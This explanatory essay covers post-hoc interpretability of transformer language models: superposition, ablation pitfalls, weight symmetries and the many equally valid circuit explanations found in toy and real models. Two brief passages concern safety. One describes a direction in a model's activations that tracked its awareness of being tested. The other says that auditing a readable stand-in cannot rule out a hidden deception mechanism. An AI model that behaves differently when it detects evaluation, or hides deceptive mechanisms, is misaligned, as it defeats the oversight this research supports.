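# Post-hoc interpretability of dense language models and the ambiguity of its explanations

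## What it means to recover knowledge from a trained language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers choose an architecture and a body of training text, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. The developers don't program in the fact that Paris is the capital of France or the rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. The trained model still correctly completes sentences that depend on such knowledge, so it must contain that knowledge in some form. Interpretability researchers try to find out what that form is and how the model computes with it.

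Most of this research is post-hoc, meaning that it begins after training has ended and uses tools that played no part in the training. Post-hoc methods have produced explanations of many behaviours, but several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour often pass the same tests. How serious this problem is depends partly on how the models work and partly on what the explanation will be used for.

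### Inside a dense transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream: a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

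x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + Neurons(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the relevance of that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into fractions that add up to one, and uses them to add a weighted blend of information from those positions to the stream. The neuron layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the classic choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to the stream's size. The numbers produced by the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations. More generally, activations are any values the model computes for a given input, while weights stay fixed after training.

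Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this property as central to interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual parts.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

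L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i),

the average, over the N positions in a text, of how badly the model predicted the token that actually came. Nothing in this formula rewards a model for keeping a fact in one place, or in a form that a person could find. A transformer of this ordinary sort, with almost all its weights nonzero and no part trained to carry a named meaning, is a dense language model.

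### Why neurons and weights are hard to read

A single weight is hard to interpret alone because it connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one neuron, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights. The coordinates are also hard to interpret individually. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles them out, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the computation. Neurons look more promising because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

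The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a model must keep track of three features in a stream with only two coordinates: whether the text is in French, whether it concerns cooking, and whether it stands inside quotation marks. There are too few coordinates to give each feature its own. But each can have its own direction, with the three spread evenly around a circle:

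French = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), quotation = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the stored vector by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. If only French is present, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative readings with zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If French and cooking are both present, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few features occur together.

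Inspecting the coordinates one at a time is confusing because each responds to more than one feature. The first rises for French and falls for cooking and quotation marks, while the second rises for cooking and falls for quotation marks. The full vector is also ambiguous. French alone at strength 1 gives (1, 0), but so does French at strength 2 with cooking and quotation marks at strength 1 each. Choosing between these readings requires an extra assumption, such as that as few features as possible are active. The sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, relies on an assumption of this kind.

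Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. Neurons are also more useful for analysis than researchers once thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit being a part of the network said to produce one behaviour by itself. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the neuron layer. Arora and colleagues used the activations in the middle of the layer and found circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better way of scoring importance, they found a circuit of some 200 neurons that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and was about as compact as those found with sparse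 autoencoders. Neurons are therefore a reasonable unit for tracing a computation, though this result does not show that each of the 200 has one meaning.

### Explanations after the fact and transparency by construction

The alternative to post-hoc work is to train a model whose parts are readable from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two approaches by whether the readable part lies on the path from input to output, so that changing it directly changes the output. A layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass meets this test. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations, does not, because the model runs the same without it.

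Built-in transparency here also requires that training itself placed the readable parts on the path. Neurons in a dense model lie on the path, and some happen to be readable, but they don't qualify because training did nothing to make them so. Even when a design meets this requirement, the guarantee can be partial. Gao and colleagues count as built-in some hybrid designs in which a side channel carries information around the readable part, so some of the output arrives by a route nobody can read. Madsen and colleagues are stricter and set five conditions, the first of which is a place on the path.

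*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an early essay on how to define interpretability, grants that post-hoc interpretations often leave unclear how a model works. It argues that they are still useful because researchers can apply them to an opaque model without giving up any predictive performance.

### Presence, use, location and mechanism

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers who report finding this knowledge inside the model may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

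Researchers who say they have recovered knowledge from a model may mean only that the information is present. If a probe can detect from the activations that a sentence is about France, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not that it uses the property. Neuroscientists had already found this gap between encoding and use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people later categorised it.

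Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which replaces a part's value with zero, its average or its value from another input, and measures what changes. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, and picked out twelve influential neurons. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did nothing. When Yavuz instead gave the twelve neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry anything about Paris in particular, even though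 most researchers would take the zeroing result as a success.

The opposite error is possible too. If an ablation has no effect, the part may still be in use, because other parts can compensate.

A claim about location identifies the layers or neurons where interventions have the largest effect. This helps researchers decide where to look next, but it doesn't explain what happens there, and the effect itself can mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds' song, but permanently destroying the same region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream.

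Mechanism, the most demanding of the four, is the steps by which the stored information becomes an answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the mapping from the algorithm's variables to particular activations. To test such an explanation, Hu and colleagues propose that researchers state the operation a part performs, derive from it which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not, and then examine how the parts depend on each other.

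### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always imply different distributions of data, so that enough data would determine the values. Suppose that every measurement is the sum of two unknown constants, a and b, plus random noise. With enough measurements, we can estimate a + b as precisely as we like, but we can't determine a and b separately. If the sum is 7, then 3 and 4 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 5. If we also assumed that a equals b, the data would determine both.

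Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria, apart from trivial relabelling. Two explanations are incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the model. A physicist and a chemist can therefore describe the same flame differently without disagreeing. Without this restriction, asking whether an explanation is unique would be trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the point formally: any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, and changing the level of abstraction always produces more interpretations.

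### Three layers of non-uniqueness

Several different facts go by the name of non-uniqueness, and they have different consequences.

Different weight settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not what the model computes. An explanation of one version applies to the other once the neurons are renamed.

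A single network with fixed weights can have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands for a tiny network that computes one logical function. Yavuz looked for the same thing in pre-trained language models with one to two billion parameters, using questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone. This usually changed the model's answer from the final one to the intermediate one, in this example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all twelve changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. These alternatives were much more frequent where the model had been unsure to begin with,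 although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports whole circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Two separately trained models can give the same answer to every test question and still work differently inside. Madsen and colleagues consider this the deeper problem for post-hoc methods, because a perfectly faithful explanation of one model may contradict an equally faithful explanation of the other. The contradiction is not a problem if the aim is to explain one particular model, but it is when researchers study a readable substitute for a model and assume that the original works the same way.

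### When ambiguity is irreducible

Here, an ambiguity is irreducible if more data, compute or care cannot remove it while the method's criteria stay the same. The ambiguity in the constants a and b is an example. It is irreducible only relative to those criteria, because adding an assumption changes them and may remove the ambiguity.

The cases above differ under this definition. Swapping neurons only relabels them, so that case doesn't need resolving. The twelve neurons in the capital-city test appeared to carry an answer under one form of ablation but not under a better one, which removed the doubt. The 17 cases in which two separate groups of neurons could each tip the answer are harder to resolve. All 4,096 subsets have already been tested, so more computation wouldn't help, and both groups qualify as long as the criterion is "tips the answer".

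A different criterion might help. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice preparing a movement, in which a motor area in each half of the brain holds the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Both results fit a single account in which either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, so it is not useful to ask which side really holds it. Some rival explanations of language models may likewise be parts of one explanation that includes the redundancy. Others, such as two different algorithms for the same output, are harder to combine. Calling an ambiguity irreducible without qualification would require showing that it remains under every criterion now in use, and most experiments support only much weaker claims.

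### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

On the pragmatic view, this ambiguity need not be a problem. An explanation is good if it helps people predict and control what the model does, and two different explanations can both do this. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics said that a method for finding algorithms inside networks could misrepresent the real mechanism. Its defenders replied, among other things, that people could still use its explanations to predict and control behaviour. Barez and colleagues give a practical example in which researchers found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that tracked its awareness of being tested. Without a full account of the mechanism, the researchers could suppress this direction and observe how the model then behaved.

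The opposing view is that understanding a model means knowing how it actually computes, so a method that certifies two incompatible accounts has not provided understanding. This view is partly psychological, since people find rival explanations unsatisfying, and that part should carry little weight. Another difficulty for the view is that evidence may never single out one theory. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but predict the same observations. This is a mild case, though, because physicists can translate between the two, whereas nobody has supplied such a translation for most rival explanations of a network.

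The better argument for uniqueness concerns safety. Some researchers want to examine a model and conclude that it contains no mechanism for deception. Barez and colleagues observe that searching a readable stand-in for the model cannot justify that conclusion, because the original may produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. Pragmatists also have reason to care about this problem. If two explanations pass the same tests but disagree about an untested input, their past success gives no reason to trust one over the other.

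## Two sets of weights that compute the same function

Swapping two neurons is the simplest way to change a transformer's weights without changing its outputs. Other changes affect many more weights, and one alters almost every matrix in the model. These changes matter for interpretability because a statement about a single weight, or a single coordinate of the residual stream, may be true of one model and false of another that computes the same function.

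### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be a rotation of the residual stream's vector space. R preserves all lengths and angles, and its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. Suppose we want a second model whose residual stream holds Rx wherever the first model's holds x.

Some matrices write to the stream: the table of token vectors and the last matrix of each attention and neuron layer. Others read from it: the matrices at the start of each layer and the final one that scores the vocabulary. Write W_out for any writer and W_in for any reader, and change them like this:

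W_out → R W_out

W_in → W_in Rᵀ

Each writer now adds a rotated contribution, and a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum, so the whole stream turns together. Each reader turns it back before doing anything else:

(W_in Rᵀ)(R W_out) = W_in (RᵀR) W_out = W_in W_out

Every neuron and attention head therefore receives the same numbers as before, and the final scores don't change. The whole model must use the same R, because the stream carries contributions from early layers to late ones. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARO* on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. Using one rotation throughout left its predictions essentially unchanged, while using a separate random rotation for each matrix shifted them significantly.

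The rescaling steps between layers could spoil this argument. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its d coordinates before a layer reads it:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The divisor depends only on the length of x, which a rotation preserves, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R RMSNorm(x). But models usually then multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which depends on the axes. Stretching the first coordinate before a rotation gives a different result from stretching it afterwards. Since the scales form a diagonal matrix and the next operation is another matrix, W_in, we can multiply the two and store the product as a new W_in. The normalisation then has no scales, so the equation holds exactly.

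*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for transformers in general. The proof also covers LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. To compress models, the researchers rotated the stream so that its variation fell mostly on some coordinates, then deleted the others. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

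If the learned scales are left in place, the coordinates can only be reordered and have their signs flipped without changing the function. Sweeney (2026) proved this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, provided that no two coordinates have identical scales throughout the model. Coordinate numbers are still arbitrary, since coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function.

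### An example with two coordinates

A toy model has a stream with two coordinates, which researchers often call channels. Channel 1 is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and channel 2 is 1 for animals and −1 for objects. To score "are" as the next word, the model multiplies the stream by the vector (2, 0), which gives twice channel 1. We build the twin by rotating everything by 45 degrees, which turns the vector for "are" into (1.41, 1.41).

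| Noun | Stream in the first model | Stream in the twin | Score for "are" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2 |
| dog | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | −2 |
| cups | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 |
| cup | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | −2 |

Every stream vector here has a root mean square of 1, so RMS normalisation changes nothing in either model. "Channel 1 means plural" is true of the first model but not of the twin, where channel 1 is zero for both "dogs" and "cup".

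An ablation doesn't establish the claim either, because its effect differs between the two models. If we set channel 1 to zero just before the model scores "are", the first model gives 0 for all four nouns and no longer distinguishes singular from plural. The twin still gives 2 for "dogs" and −2 for "cup", and gives 0 for the other two. To reproduce the first model's result in the twin, we would have to remove the direction (0.71, 0.71), to which the rotation maps channel 1.

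### Freedom inside the layers

Attention has a freedom of its own. To score how relevant position j is to position i, a head turns the stream vector at i into a query and the one at j into a key, and multiplies them:

score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

W_Q and W_K affect a head's attention scores only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the general transformation: for any invertible matrix A, replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K, and A cancels. Since A can stretch and skew as well as rotate, the individual coordinates of a query have even less meaning than those of the residual stream. Likewise, W_V and W_O, which determine what a head copies, affect its output only through their product.

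Rotary position encoding, which the Llama and Qwen models use, narrows the freedom in queries and keys. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. This happens between W_Q and W_K, so A now cancels only if applying it before the encoding gives the same result as applying it after. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that a rotation meets this condition only if it rotates each pair separately. In a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the rotation's free parameters from 8,128 to 64. A can also multiply both coordinates of a pair by the same factor in the queries and divide them by that factor in the keys. The encoding doesn't change the values, so the freedom in W_V and W_O remains. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that, except in degenerate cases, the only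 other symmetry within standard attention without rotary encoding is reordering the heads.

In a neuron layer, the output is a sum with one term per neuron:

output = Σ uᵢ f(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ holds the neuron's incoming weights, uᵢ its outgoing weights, and f is the nonlinear function. The order of the terms makes no difference, so we can reorder the neurons freely. If f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. The survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, derives this from the fact that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c.

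We can't, however, rotate the neurons into each other without changing the function. Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair through 45 degrees first, we get 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The nonlinearity therefore fixes the neurons up to their order and, for ReLU, their scale.

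### What every version has in common

An explanation applies to all these versions of a model if it doesn't refer to the axes of the stream or the coordinates inside a head. One way to do this is to multiply matrices until the rows and columns of the product each correspond to tokens or neurons. In the toy model, the vector for "dogs" times the vector for "are" gives 2 in both versions. In a real model, once the learned scales have been absorbed, a row of a late layer's W_in times a column of an early layer's W_out gives the strength of the direct connection between two neurons, before normalisation.

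Some products of weight matrices still differ between versions. W_Qᵀ W_K acts on vectors in the residual stream on both sides, so rotating the stream by R changes it to R W_Qᵀ W_K Rᵀ. Multiplying by token vectors on both sides gives a table of how strongly each token's vector attends to each other token's. If we ignore position encoding, this table is the same in every version.

A direction can also carry over from one set of weights to the other if we identify it by what it does. "The direction that raises the score of 'are' relative to 'is'" picks out one direction in each toy model, with different coordinates but the same role. Measurements of size need more care because, as Mazaheri (2026) points out in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, any network has a counterpart that computes the same function but whose stream is larger or smaller by a chosen factor at each depth. A pattern in the raw size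 of a representation across layers may therefore have no bearing on the model's behaviour. Mazaheri instead ranks vocabulary words after the model's final normalisation, where the factor cancels.

To test how misleading coordinate names can be in practice, Sweeney used a standard method to list the ten most important coordinates in each of four language models. After an exact relabelling of the stream, each new list shared no coordinate numbers with the old one. When Sweeney translated the numbers back, all ten matched.

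This ambiguity is harmless as long as researchers state their explanations in invariant terms, but harmful when they treat a channel number as part of the mechanism. The two sets of weights describe the same computation, and a known matrix translates exactly between them. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counted only about 1.5 million redundant parameters in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, or 1.3%, although this redundancy can allow nearly every weight in the model to change.

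### Models trained from different seeds

Two models trained from different seeds (random starting points) do not compute exactly the same function, so none of the results above guarantees that a rotation connects them. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposed that a rotation does connect them, at least approximately.

McCann studied nine versions of Pythia-70m, an open language model with about 70 million parameters and 512 stream coordinates, along with toy transformers of 104,448 parameters that track nested brackets. For each pair of models, McCann ran the same text through both and calculated the single rotation that best aligned their activations. McCann then tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one model could reconstruct the activations of the other. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

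Average scores in Pythia ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers without the rotation, and from 0.85 to 0.99 with it. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected of a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and a statistical test showed no difference between the distribution of their angles and that of random rotations.

The weights did not match, though McCann measured this only in the toy models. McCann searched for reorderings, rescalings and rotations that would bring the weights of four models onto those of a fifth. The target was a mean squared error below 0.001 in every matrix, but the worst matrix in each pair still had an error between 0.26 and 0.30. McCann also used the effect of removing each of ten components from one model to predict the effect of removing its counterpart from another. The predictions correlated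 with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. Corresponding components therefore differed in importance, even though the models had learned almost the same behaviour.

A rotation could score well on reconstruction by matching the overall shape of the data without matching individual features. In the toy models, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations, nearly as high as the 0.98 to 0.99 it reached on rotated activations from another seed. A stricter test is whether each of the autoencoder's units, or latents, is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from under 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, a clear improvement that still leaves much of the difference between the models unexplained.

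It is also unclear whether the rotation is really random. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different Pythia seeds and, without applying any rotation, found that their learned directions at intermediate layers matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. If a random rotation separated the two streams, the directions needed to rebuild them should have rotated as well. McCann concludes that comparing these directions is a misleading test of whether features transfer, which seems right but doesn't explain why the directions match.

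The statistical test can't rule out a mild preference for the model's own coordinates, because it examines the angles of a rotation and not its axes. There is reason to expect such a preference. Gong and colleagues note that the geometry of Adam, a standard optimiser, changes under rotation, so training may produce some equivalent versions of a model more often than others. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares native axes with randomly chosen ones, using Pythia models that differ only in their seed, at each of five sizes. Its title describes the axes as partially canonical, which would be inconsistent with a uniformly random rotation.

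It is not yet known whether the result extends to larger models. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that the best rotation explained only 15% of the variance in held-out activations, while a linear map that could also stretch and skew explained 47%. The two models come from different generations and differ in more than their seed, so the comparison doesn't refute McCann's hypothesis. But it does show that a good rotation isn't guaranteed between two models of similar design.

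McCann's failure to match the weights is not conclusive, because the search was not exhaustive and some of the mismatch came from attention heads that the models barely use. But if the mismatch is genuine, the models differ by more than a relabelling. Researchers might then be able to use a rotation to translate a description of directions from one seed to another, but they would still have to identify which components perform the computation in each seed.

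## A small logic network with tens of thousands of valid explanations

Méloux and colleagues arrived at tens of thousands of explanations for a single network by testing every candidate, which is feasible only in a very small network. Theirs has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has no attention and no residual stream, so each layer simply feeds the next. Its task was XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One formula for it is:

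A XOR B = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

This formula means that at least one input is on, but not both. Other formulas produce the same output through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues used two strategies to work out which steps the network computes and where.

### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

The first strategy starts by locating a circuit, which here means any set of neurons and connections that contains a path from the inputs to the output. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what remained as a separate network. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. They found 85 circuits with an error of zero.

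A circuit alone doesn't show what its neurons compute. To interpret a circuit, the researchers chose a cutoff for each neuron, treated activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a logic gate that matched the resulting values. They called this mapping consistent if running the network one step and then converting the activation to 0 or 1 always gives the same value as converting first and then applying the gate.

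The trouble is that one neuron can match several gates. Suppose a neuron's activation falls as more inputs are on:

| A | B | Activation | Read with a cutoff of 0.25 | Read with a cutoff of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" (NAND) with the lower cutoff and "neither" (NOR) with the higher one. One circuit in a second XOR network has 24 consistent interpretations. In half of them, the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR, and in the other half the reverse is true. The 85 circuits in the original network had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total, not counting relabellings that only exchange 0 and 1.

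Describing neurons with more than two values would remove some of this ambiguity. The neuron in the table has three levels, so we could describe it completely as tracking how many inputs are on, and both gates would follow from that description. The researchers allowed only two-valued gates, so we have to choose between them. Allowing three values would not, however, reduce the number of circuits.

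### Proposing an algorithm and then looking for it

The second strategy starts with a formula and searches for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test is interchange intervention accuracy, which compares the effects of swapping the same value in the formula and in the network.

In the formula above, NOT (A AND B) is 0 for a base input with both A and B on, and 1 for a source input with only B on. The formula's output for the base input is 0. If we copy the source's value of NOT (A AND B) into the base calculation and leave A OR B alone, the output changes to 1. If a neuron holds this value, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should change the network's output in the same way. The accuracy is the share of the 16 possible pairs of inputs for which the formula and the network give the same output after the swap.

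Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas by hand and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, even after filtering out nested ones. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is located.

These totals overstate how many distinct theories a person would recognise, though there is still more than one. In the second network, the researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four had perfect mappings. One was the formula above. Another, NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), negates both of its intermediate values and maps them to the same neurons, so it is little more than a relabelling. The other two add a redundant step. All four therefore depend on whether both inputs are on and whether neither is. The explanations differ more substantially about location, because either of two neurons could hold A OR B in the first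 formula.

### Larger networks and simpler explanations

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

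Training the network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained the network on up to four logic gates at once, and then levelled off. A network that computes more gates presumably has fewer spare neurons. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also much wider, which might increase it. We can't determine from the toy results which effect is larger.

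Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

To try more realistic data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its last layers were only three neurons wide, so the researchers could enumerate the circuits there, and they found 3,209. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. The ambiguity remained with natural images, although the part of the network they searched was still tiny.

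Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out, and they question whether it would be reasonable to reject a completely different mechanism because it uses one more neuron. Simplicity also depends on what one counts, since the circuit with the fewest neurons may not have the shortest formula. More fundamentally, training didn't reward the network for working in the way that is easiest to describe. The researchers suggest a stricter criterion, that an explanation should account for every part of the network, including why the parts it omits don't matter.

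### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so researchers look for counterexamples. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model reads text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuits consist of connections between components, in which one component reads what another has written to the residual stream.

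Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do this task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were right on every example, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers then ran 20 searches with the penalty, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits.

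Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many distinct mechanisms for the task. Their results suggest a more modest conclusion, because those 11 connections alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. Counting every connection equally obscures how much a few of them contribute. The two nearly separate circuits also aren't independent backups, because removing the first from the model lowers accuracy to 46% even though over 90% of the second remains.

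The same study shows the limits of preferring the simplest circuit. The researchers reduced the 11 connections to three, which run from the input through the first neuron layer and one late attention head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7% of the time. But its attention head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably relies on something crude, such as one name appearing twice. The full model may well do something more sophisticated. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

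*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests directly whether circuits that look different also work differently. The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, lists of random words in which a five-word sequence appeared twice. The model had to copy the word that had followed the sequence the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture. For each model in each of these five conditions, the researchers extracted three circuits, 75 in all. They used ACDC, a method that tests connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

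Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more. In the four larger models, rarer words also produced larger circuits. These results alone do not establish that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism.

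The functional tests suggested the opposite. Adding the connections found in only one band to a core shared by all conditions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit. Swapping activations between bands in these models also transferred the right answer at least 94% of the time.

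These tests could have detected a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Six of the models demonstrably used different components for these two rules. In those models, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

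The researchers also found that a common way of evaluating circuits can hide such differences, because it keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. Evaluating the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. The results leave open whether the models contain several independent routes or whether ACDC merely removes different dispensable connections each time.

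Yavuz found two separate groups of neurons that could each change the answer in 17 cases: 3 of the 10 eligible cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. The models' confidence may explain much of this variation. Where the raw score of the right answer led by less than 4, separate groups existed in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. In the other nine cases with a larger lead, any two groups that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. When a model's confidence is low, a small change in the scores is enough to alter its answer, and many groups of neurons can produce that change, so these groups aren't necessarily separate mechanisms.

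Some differences between circuits do reflect different computations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2. After prohibiting the three core connections, they could no longer find accurate circuits for the whole task, but they could once they separated the sentences by the order in which the names appear. Part of the ambiguity here came from treating two kinds of sentence as one task, and defining the behaviour more narrowly removes that part.

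### How much the analyst's choices matter

The choice of ablation can determine which circuit researchers find. Setting a connection to zero removes everything it carries. Replacing its value with one from a different input removes only what differs between the two inputs, so features they share, such as the sentence structure, remain. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 with the same threshold for both methods, the circuits averaged 353 connections with replacement values and 2,195 with zeros.

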